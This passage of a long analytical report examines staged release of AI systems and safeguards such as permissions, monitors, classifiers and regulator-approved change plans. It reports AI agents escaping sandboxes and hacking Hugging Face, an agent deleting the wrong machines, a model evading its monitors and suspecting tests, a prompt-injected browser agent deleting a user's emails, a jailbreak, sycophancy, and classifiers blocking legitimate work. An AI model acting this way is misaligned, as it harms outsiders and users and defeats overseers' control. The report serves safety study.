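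OpenAI's experience in 2026 may be a smaller example of this pattern. California alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If most did little damage, a developer who judged the risk by a typical incident would have badly underestimated the worst one.

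### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security holes. It had reduced their safeguards because it expected a sandbox to contain them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The models escaped the sandbox and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and found that they were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened, Forlini reported.

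The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But it had to rebuild parts of its systems, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. The damage seems modest for an attack of this size, though Hugging Face had no say in whether to accept the risk.

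The attack mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. The model's exposure was better measured by how many agents were running and what they could reach than by its number of customers, which was zero.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the models were more dangerous to outsiders during testing than they would have been after release. Developers have a reason to test without safeguards, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But without safeguards, outsiders depend almost entirely on the sandbox for protection.

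Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to descriptions of an AI "going rogue", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". His point about responsibility is fair, but it doesn't make the technical problem smaller, since OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack anyone outside the test.

OpenAI added more isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. California sued the company on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state argues that unsafe testing puts outsiders (companies, public bodies and people online) at more risk than its benefits to society can justify, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California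 sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The state wants up to $2,500 per proven violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct and court orders changing OpenAI's conduct. These remedies would give the company a much stronger reason to protect outsiders.

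### Limits on users and permissions

Capping the number of users is the simplest way to limit exposure, but it excludes people who would benefit. At Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to restrict the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Forlini reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI did not name. A hospital whose software supplier was not in the group would have to wait, while attackers could keep using the tools they already had. OpenAI also gives up some sales, and it regards defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue.

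Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from each failure. When Sol could not find the three virtual machines its user wanted to delete, it picked three others and forcibly removed working files. If its credentials had covered only the three machines the user named, the attempt would have produced an error message. However, someone has to decide in advance what access each task requires. The agent will keep stopping if they grant too little, and the restrictions will offer little protection if they grant too much.

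### Human approval

A developer can also require a person to approve each action. If each of the shopping agent's 50,000 actions takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes about 417 hours. Reviewers who catch 90% of failures would cut the expected loss from $50,000 to $5,000 if the agent fails 1% of the time, which saves about $108 per hour of checking. If the agent fails only 0.1% of the time, they would save about $11 an hour, which may not be worth their time.

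Requiring approval lowers the expected loss, but the maximum is still $5 million because reviewers could approve every bad purchase. A weak check can give little protection. In the British visa case, staff reviewed every flagged recording but lacked the training to tell when the system was wrong.

Asking for approval only when an action looks suspicious requires less human review. OpenAI does this with Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where users may have to review an action after an automatic monitor pauses the task. But if the monitor misses a bad action, nobody is asked to review it.

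### Monitoring that can stop a task

A monitor limits harm by stopping an agent after it starts to go wrong. The amount of harm depends on the time between the first bad action and the stop. Suppose an agent with no cap on its actions wastes $100 a minute. It will waste $500 if the monitor stops it after five minutes, $12,000 after two hours, and about $1 million after a week.

Detecting a problem does not by itself stop it. California alleges that on 20 September 2026 another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's report of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that account is right, an automatic stop would have ended the run about two hours earlier, while faster detection would have saved only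 minutes.

OpenAI gave Astra a monitor that can stop tasks automatically, using classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions. The monitor sometimes interrupts legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. For API customers, the task then stops, so someone who leaves an agent running overnight could return to find that a false alarm halted it after ten minutes.

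Automatic stopping works best against a series of small losses. If the first bad action deletes a company's only copy of its records, stopping the agent a second later won't bring them back. The developer therefore needs to prevent such actions through permissions or check them before they happen. Automatic stopping also depends on the monitor detecting the harmful action, and OpenAI had found in testing that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors.

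### Classifiers and the safety margin

A classifier looks for dangerous requests and answers, and blocks the ones it finds. Some requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. For example, a request to find security holes in a program could come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix them.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

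| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The large margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each extra harmful request. If blocking a harmless request costs a user $1 in lost time, the large margin is worthwhile when the average harmful request would do more than $1,000 of damage. That is plausible for serious cyberattacks but not for spam. Anthropic did not give either error rate in its account of Fable 5, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for the real system.

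The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly expose requests inside the margin, from narrow ones that unlock a particular harmful behaviour and universal ones that unlock a whole class of them. It classes the jailbreak that Amazon found, which led to Fable 5's suspension, as minor. A margin is little use against a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June.

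The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A blocked user receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Wrongly blocking a request therefore does less harm than a complete refusal would, as long as the older model is good enough for the job.

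Anthropic later reduced some of these drawbacks. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. This mainly helped people with ordinary questions about things such as symptoms and lab results. The next version, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocked 60% fewer cybersecurity requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. But some of that improvement came from a rule change that let people use the model to find security holes, though not to write exploits for them, so the 60% figure overstates how much better the classifier became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

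Users can work around a block more easily if they know about it. At launch, Fable 5 also restricted its help with developing advanced language models, and the people affected were not told. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers complained, the company made the restrictions visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", Fortune (2026) reported. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Although the percentage was small, the restrictions mostly affected one group, whose members might have relied on deliberately limited answers without knowing it.

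A blocked request can be especially harmful in an emergency. During its investigation of the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 events with models from commercial providers. This required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would normally take days. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but it did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

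Developers usually combine classifiers with refusals and monitoring. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But a disguise that works on the model may also work on the classifier, so more attacks than that are likely to get through.

### Models that anyone can download

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because no outside company could block its requests, but no outside company can block an attacker using the same model either. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor what users do or suspend their access. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and they can remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already removed refusals from thousands of text models this way.

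Researchers have tried to make models resist such changes. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might add only minutes of work and tens of dollars of computing to an attack, assuming the attacker had suitable training data.

A more promising method is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. This has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some experiments, although one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Like a classifier's safety margin, filtering can also block harmless material. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but discarded many harmless documents. A model without dangerous knowledge can still answer dangerous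 questions if someone gives it a relevant textbook. Filtering may also be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders.

Publishing a model is irreversible, so a developer has a strong reason to try narrower access first. The developer can offer the model through an API, and let people fine-tune it there, while watching for unexpected uses. Casper and colleagues discuss three further steps between a hosted model and a published one.

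Split deployment puts some of the model's layers on the user's computer and keeps the rest on the developer's server. Users get more control than they would through an ordinary API, but they cannot run the model without the server, so the developer can still cut them off. The server and the user's computer have to exchange data for every token, or piece of a word, that the model generates. If each exchange adds 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers or train replacements for them. This is easy when the hidden part is small, but nobody knows how much harder it becomes for larger models with more layers hidden.

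Hardware locking restricts a model to specific secure machines. This could keep copies from spreading, but it requires specialised equipment that smaller developers and users may not be able to afford. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would let a developer publish an encrypted model and keep sole control over preparing inputs for it. Current homomorphic encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b is more than 1,000 times larger. Casper and colleagues expect both methods to be useful only in niche applications, at best.

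All these controls end when the developer publishes the full model. A trial behind an API can show how people use a model with its safeguards in place, but it may reveal little about what they could do after removing those safeguards. The developer can test this by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks before publishing it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

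## Setting the stages and the conditions for widening access

Caps on users, permissions and spending reduce harm only while they are in place, so a developer also has to decide when to lift them. A cautious release can move through five stages: use inside the organisation, a shadow run in which the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its output, selected testers, a limited public group, and general release. Many releases skip at least one stage. A new chatbot, for example, may have no existing process to run alongside in a shadow run.

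An exit condition is the evidence a developer requires before moving a release to the next stage. A useful one specifies a limit for each kind of failure, the number of uses the developer must check, and the result that would send the release back a stage. "No serious errors in 3,000 checked cases" is a usable condition, and by the rule for clean tests it excludes serious error rates above 0.1%. Any result can satisfy a condition like "when we are confident", so it can't be used. Developers should write the condition before the stage begins, when they don't yet know which limits the system would pass.

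### From internal use to general release

During internal use, staff give the system real work and the engineers who built it can read the logs. This is how OpenAI learned that its long-running model would break out of a sandbox to post its results. But staff know the system's weak points and tend to forgive its mistakes, so their use is poor evidence of how outsiders will use it. The group should include people who did not help build the system, such as finance and support staff, working with accounts whose loss would do little harm. The stage can end when the system has done a fixed amount of work without a new kind of severe failure, the monitors have caught failures that engineers planted, and the team has practised withdrawing the system.

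A shadow run measures a system's errors on real cases before they can harm anyone. Suppose a benefits office runs a new system on 10,000 claims that its clerks also decide, and only the clerks' decisions count. The two disagree on 300 claims. Experts review those and find that the system was wrong on 120 and the clerks on 180. Both could also be wrong on claims where they agree, so the experts check a random 500 of the other 9,700 and find five errors, which suggests about 97 across all 9,700. Adding these to each count gives an error rate of about 2.2% for the system and 2.8% for the clerks. Before ending the stage, the office should also check whom the errors affect, since a system with fewer mistakes overall could still wrongly reject more disabled people.

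After a shadow run, the office still won't know what happens when clerks rely on the system. A clerk who sees a recommendation may stop reading the file, and then nobody catches the system's mistakes. Shadow runs are also less useful for agents, because an agent's emails aren't sent during the run and so nobody replies to them.

Selected testers act on the system's outputs, so they can show how people rely on it and where it disrupts their work. The developer needs testers who will report problems, can recover from a mistake, and together cover the intended uses. These aims conflict because the people who can most easily recover from a mistake are rarely those it would hurt most. Selected testers are also too few to reveal rare failures or attract many attackers. The developer should end this stage only when severe failures are rare among outputs that reviewers have checked. A lack of complaints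 is weaker evidence because testers won't notice every error.

A limited public release works best if the developer picks the users at random from everyone who would get the general release. The developer can then compare them with people who still have the old version. Suppose 2 users in 1,000 normally make a serious complaint each month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the developer needs about 12,000 people in each group, so it would probably not detect the change with only 1,000 users. The developer can end the stage once the groups are large enough to detect an unacceptable increase and none has been found. Even a large random trial can't reveal effects that appear only when nearly everyone has the system, such as schools changing how they set homework.

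General release brings out the rarest failures and attracts the most attackers. No later stage follows, so the developer needs to set a failure rate at which it will narrow access or restore the old version. It can also keep a small random group of users on the old version for a while to compare the two.

### Recidiviz's written scheme

Recidiviz, an American nonprofit, makes software for prisons, probation and parole. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) sets out Recidiviz's stages for releasing a tool that transcribes officers' meetings with the people they supervise and picks out the important information.

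| Phase | Officers testing the tool | Outputs that people review | Weekly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | All, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | All, with automated grading in parallel | 50 meetings |
| Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 10%, including all flagged outputs | 200 meetings |
| General availability | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, with automated grading of everything | None |

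Reviewers grade each output by what it could lead to. A BAD output, such as a note that someone uses drugs when they said the opposite, could cause the wrong official response. A PARTIAL output has significant mistakes, such as a task assigned to the wrong person, that cause hassle but don't put anyone at risk. A GOOD output has only the minor distortions that a human note-taker might introduce. To advance, the tool must meet separate limits for BAD and PARTIAL outputs, and both limits tighten at each phase. A sustained spike in errors returns the tool to the previous phase, and Recidiviz has criteria for going back even after full release.

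Separate limits are better than a single accuracy score. If a new version cut PARTIAL outputs from 6% to 3% but raised BAD ones from 0.5% to 1%, its overall accuracy would rise even though the tool had become more dangerous.

The limited unsupervised phase also tests the automated grader, another AI model, while people still read every output. Recidiviz can therefore find out what the grader misses before relying on it. It has to rely on the grader heavily in the capped phase, when people read 10% of up to 200 meetings a week, or about 20, compared with up to 50 in the phase before. Flagged outputs count towards those 20, so if the grader flags many, people will read few of the ones it passed.

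Inagaki writes that advancing "isn't a judgment call", but gives neither the limits nor the period over which the tool must meet them. The period matters a lot. Suppose the rule were one week of 50 meetings without a BAD output. A tool that produces BAD outputs in 3% of meetings has a 22% chance of passing in a given week, and a 63% chance of passing at least once in four weeks. If the rule required four clean weeks in a row, the tool's chance of passing in those four weeks would be about 0.2%.

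Recidiviz also holds that overall improvement does not justify a worse outcome for any individual. No achievable limit fully meets that standard. Even at a BAD rate of 0.1%, 200 meetings a week would produce a dangerous note about every five weeks. While people read every note, they can catch a dangerous one within two days. Once they stop reading every note, the protection depends on the grader and on the officer who uses the note.

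### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic set a looser condition for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, which can read pages, click links and fill in forms using a person's logins. In August 2025 it began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* named vulnerability to prompt injection as the flaw that had to be reduced before general release. In one test of such an attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

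Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attacks designed for browsers, such as form fields that people cannot see, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic also blocked some types of sites, including financial services, and had Claude ask before making purchases or taking other high-risk actions. It then widened access in three steps.

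| Date | What changed | Attack success rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 18 December 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise plans | No new figure |
| 2026 | General release, with Claude approving many of its own actions | 0% with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.3% with Fable 5 |

The December step had already reached every paid plan, so the general release mainly widened what Claude could do without asking permission. A classifier now compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

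The attack rates come from different tests, so they overstate how steadily the flaw shrank. The fairest comparison for the November step uses an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. Anthropic found that the attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against an older model, Sonnet 4, with the pilot's safeguards, and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones, a nearly eightfold drop. If each user faced the same number of attacks, total harm would still rise once more than about 7,600 people used the extension.

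Later models reached zero on Anthropic's original test, so Anthropic switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. In the test that November, when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, attacks had succeeded 1.4% of the time against nearly the same setup. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the grader and let the model reason before acting. But the most likely reason for most of the gap is that the November test covered only attacks Anthropic already knew about, a limitation the latest zero scores share.

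Anthropic's exit condition in August 2025 was to get the percentages "much closer to zero". The November result met that condition, but a rate of 5% would have met it too. Anthropic acknowledged that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk, which suggests it judged the benefits worth that risk. If Anthropic had set a number in advance, outsiders could have checked that judgement.

### Two ways to divide access to a powerful model

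A browser agent's main flaw endangers its own users, but a model that is very good at finding security holes also endangers everyone else. Its developer therefore has to decide which people get access as well as how many.

Anthropic first released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a few organisations through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026 to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. That is over 200 a day, and people could no longer verify, disclose and patch them as fast as the model found them.

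Testing the model alone could not have shown this, because it depends on how quickly people outside Anthropic can work. It also affects who should get access next, since adding people who only find holes would lengthen the queue. Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Those maintainers can fix some of what they find.

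On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much heavier safeguards, to the public. Anthropic said these safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Verdict's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards and API access*. The partners' nine weeks of work could give Anthropic little evidence of how well the public safeguards would hold against a jailbreak like Amazon's.

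Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos in two ways. In August, it began offering Mythos 5 through existing security tools that return only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes. Users of these tools get much of the defensive benefit but cannot ask the model to steal data. In October, Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply.

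By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust.

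OpenAI gave the public GPT-6 Astra much sooner, but restricted its most dangerous functions. On 3 September it released the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access for advanced cybersecurity work followed a separate schedule, starting with a small group of alpha testers. Approved defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue were to come next, but OpenAI gave no date for that step and specified no test result that would trigger it.

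Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. A higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically for security work, including checking whether an exploit works. On one test of remote attacks, Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber, available to some Red customers, completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Blue's refusals are partly intended, because it is meant for defence. But defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and they would have to qualify for Red to get one.

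Anthropic's release order gave defenders nine weeks to find security holes before the public got a comparable model. This makes most sense when a model is much better at hacking than anything attackers have, and when people can patch many of the holes before the public release. OpenAI's order gets the benefits to ordinary users sooner, which makes more sense if the public safeguards have already been shown to work. OpenAI had delayed Astra for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but a few days with selected organisations was little time to learn how well they would work outside the company. In both cases the public version contains the dangerous skills, so restricting those skills to certain users depends on the safeguards.

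On 30 September 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted organisations in its Fairwind programme, with no date for public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that two weeks later Google opened it to developers, businesses and subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans, but not to free users. Google also planned to add hundreds of partners to Fairwind, where defenders get a version with specialised cybersecurity abilities, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

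Google kept testing Argon during those two weeks. The results Digital Trends reported at the wider launch were mostly about usefulness, such as a rise of more than 35% in code submitted by Google's own agents. They don't show which safety result, if any, led Google to end the restricted stage.

### How stages mislead

Early testers usually differ from later users. For the Chrome pilot, Anthropic wanted people without safety-critical or sensitive setups, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. This protected the testers but left out many of the uses in which an attack would do the most damage. Early testers may also be better at catching failures. If a system fails 1% of the time, and expert testers catch 80% of the failures while ordinary users catch 20%, uncaught failures will be four times as common after general release. A developer can reduce this problem by giving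 riskier users a stage of their own, with tighter caps. The developer also has to measure the right thing at each stage. The GPT-4o update that flattered users had passed a trial before release.

The model may also behave differently when it is closely monitored. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, so developers should keep checking even if no problems appear in the first stage.

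Some harms appear only after the stage has ended. A false statement in a probation record may cause no harm until a hearing six months later, so an eight-week trial that counts only actual harm would find none, however bad the notes were. Widening access in the meantime exposes more people to the harm. If a developer multiplies the number of users by ten every eight weeks, and a harm takes 24 weeks to appear, a thousand times as many people will be using the system by the time anyone sees the first case. Recidiviz partly avoids this by grading notes on the harm they could cause. That works for errors a reviewer can recognise, but not for a gradual effect such as students learning less.

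A developer may also widen access because a deadline has arrived, without the evidence to support it. Customers want access, competitors are releasing their own models, and missing an announced date is awkward. Recidiviz's partners are sometimes eager to move faster than its process allows. If Recidiviz let a tool leave the supervised phase after four weeks regardless of the results, reviewers would have seen at most 80 meetings. Even if none of those had BAD outputs, the true rate of BAD outputs could be almost 4%. A fixed period is more useful as a minimum, like the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November. The developer should move to the next stage only when that period has passed and the system has met the exit condition.

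Staging also affects who gets the benefits first and who takes the early risks. Pilot users of Claude in Chrome accepted a higher risk of attack to get early access, so people outside the pilot were in some ways better off. Being excluded from Mythos Preview was more of a disadvantage, because partners could find security holes in their own systems that others could not. Choosing companies such as Microsoft and Apple is defensible, since everyone who uses their software benefits when they fix it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added later could affect more than 100 million people. But an organisation that runs unusual software gets little from the partners' fixes.

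Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That should help organisations that cannot afford access, but it does less for independent researchers who do not protect an essential service.

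Price is a poor way to choose early users. Anthropic opened its Chrome extension to Max subscribers before those on cheaper plans, and Google left free users out of Argon's wider release. Paying customers are fewer and easier to identify, which helps limit exposure, but they are not necessarily more careful or better able to bear a loss. The testers also don't always bear the risk. In Recidiviz's scheme, officers try the tool and report its mistakes, but a wrong note could lead to the person on probation losing their liberty. That person is also the most likely to know the note is wrong, so a developer of such a tool could let them see and correct the record before the tool moves to the next stage.

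## Making the upgrades, and pausing or withdrawing a system

People often put up with a flawed system because its developer has promised to fix it. But the developer has less reason to hurry once customers are paying for the system and the engineers have started on the next one. Anyone relying on the promise needs a way to judge, before the release, whether the developer is likely to keep it.

### What makes a promise credible

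Suppose a company sells a transcription tool to probation offices, and one note in 200 contains a dangerous error, such as recording drug use that the person denied. The company could promise to "keep improving accuracy", or it could promise to cut the rate of such errors to below one note in 1,000 by 1 March, to put its head of engineering in charge, and to restrict the tool to ten officers if it misses the date.

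The second promise specifies the flaw, so the company cannot claim success by correcting spelling mistakes instead. It also sets a deadline and a numerical target, since without a target any improvement would count. Customers know whom to ask about progress. The consequence for missing the deadline matters most, because without it the company would lose nothing by being late. Restricting the tool works better than a fine here because it protects people on probation for as long as the error remains.

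The company must also be able to show that it met the target. By the rule for clean tests, this takes about 3,000 checked notes without a dangerous error. If reviewers check 50 notes a week, that will take more than a year, so the company could not credibly promise to prove the fix within three months.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which the company publishes dated safety goals. Most concern the company's defences and methods, not flaws in a particular model. Anthropic's archive page, *Previous goals*, keeps the original wording and dates, so outsiders can see what the company has changed. These are the goals it had completed or dropped by late November 2026.

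| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Study the cost of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" without matching physical security |
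| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Match outside testers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

The last goal had the clearest target. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together at beating its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic tested an automated system on the same eight questions that outsiders had worked on, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal covered only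 finding jailbreaks, not fixing them.

Other goals were easier to meet. Anthropic lets many customers use its models without the company keeping their data, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Its goal was to write a report on the problem, then either set a new goal or announce that it would not. It finished the report on time and set no new goal. Anthropic says it has begun a major project on data retention, but it has set no public deadline.

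The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the public version up to date and tested its models against it. It also challenged its own evidence that the models were aligned, though less extensively than it had planned. It stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable explanation, but Anthropic now has no dated goal specifically for alignment. Its broader goal of recording and monitoring all its critical AI development by January 2027 fills part of that gap.

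The roadmap has dates and some measurable targets, but it doesn't name an individual responsible for each goal or set a consequence for missing one. Anthropic says only that it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that these are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic argues that publishing a goal helps get its departments to cooperate, as its earlier policy did.

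The security study shows both sides of this argument. Ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it thought the staff would do more good working on basic security improvements. It may well have been right, and a rigid penalty could have discouraged a sensible decision. But the delay placed no limit on how Anthropic could use or release its models in the meantime.

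A pause would be a much stronger consequence, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached dangerous limits.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators can give promised upgrades legal force. In the United States, a company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software that a company may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes along with the original device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

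1. **A description of the modifications**, covering each change the company intends to make.
2. **A modification protocol**, setting out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. The tests need acceptance criteria, which a new version must meet before patients encounter it.
3. **An impact assessment**, weighing the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explaining how the protocol controls the risks.

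For example, a plan for software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain the software for new brands of scanner, provided it still detects at least 92% of cases on fresh images and raises no more false alarms than before. If a new version detects only 90%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer also cannot use the plan to make the software diagnose pneumonia, because planned changes must keep the device within its original intended use. For other significant changes, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

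If the protocol only required each version to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum prevents this. A manufacturer could also test one unacceptable version after another until one passes by luck. The same problem arises when a tool gets a new chance to pass every week.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff towards usable ultrasound images of the heart, so that nurses without specialist training can do some scans. Its manufacturer used a change control plan for future modifications, before Congress had written such plans into law. The FDA considered the plan but also judged the original software on its own merits. A promised upgrade cannot excuse a medical device that is unsafe when it goes on sale, whereas people who release chatbots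 often defend known flaws partly by pointing to later fixes.

The European Union's AI Act has a looser version of the same idea. A provider must normally put a high-risk system through a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43 exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after release if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in its technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will continue to comply with the law.

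For example, a company could plan to retrain its job-application software every quarter without repeating the assessment each time. It would need a new assessment if it later decided to use the software to choose which employees to dismiss and had not planned for this. The EU's approach differs most from the FDA's in who approves the plan. Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the EU assessment themselves, so they can set limits on future changes without an outside body's prior approval. AI in medical devices more often needs an independent assessor.

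Both approaches depend on someone anticipating what could go wrong. A protocol that measures how often a system misses collapsed lungs will not show that a new version has become worse for children unless it reports children's results separately.

### When the upgrade adds a flaw

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its tests but made the product worse. The company was trying to make the model more helpful. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model instead became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear.

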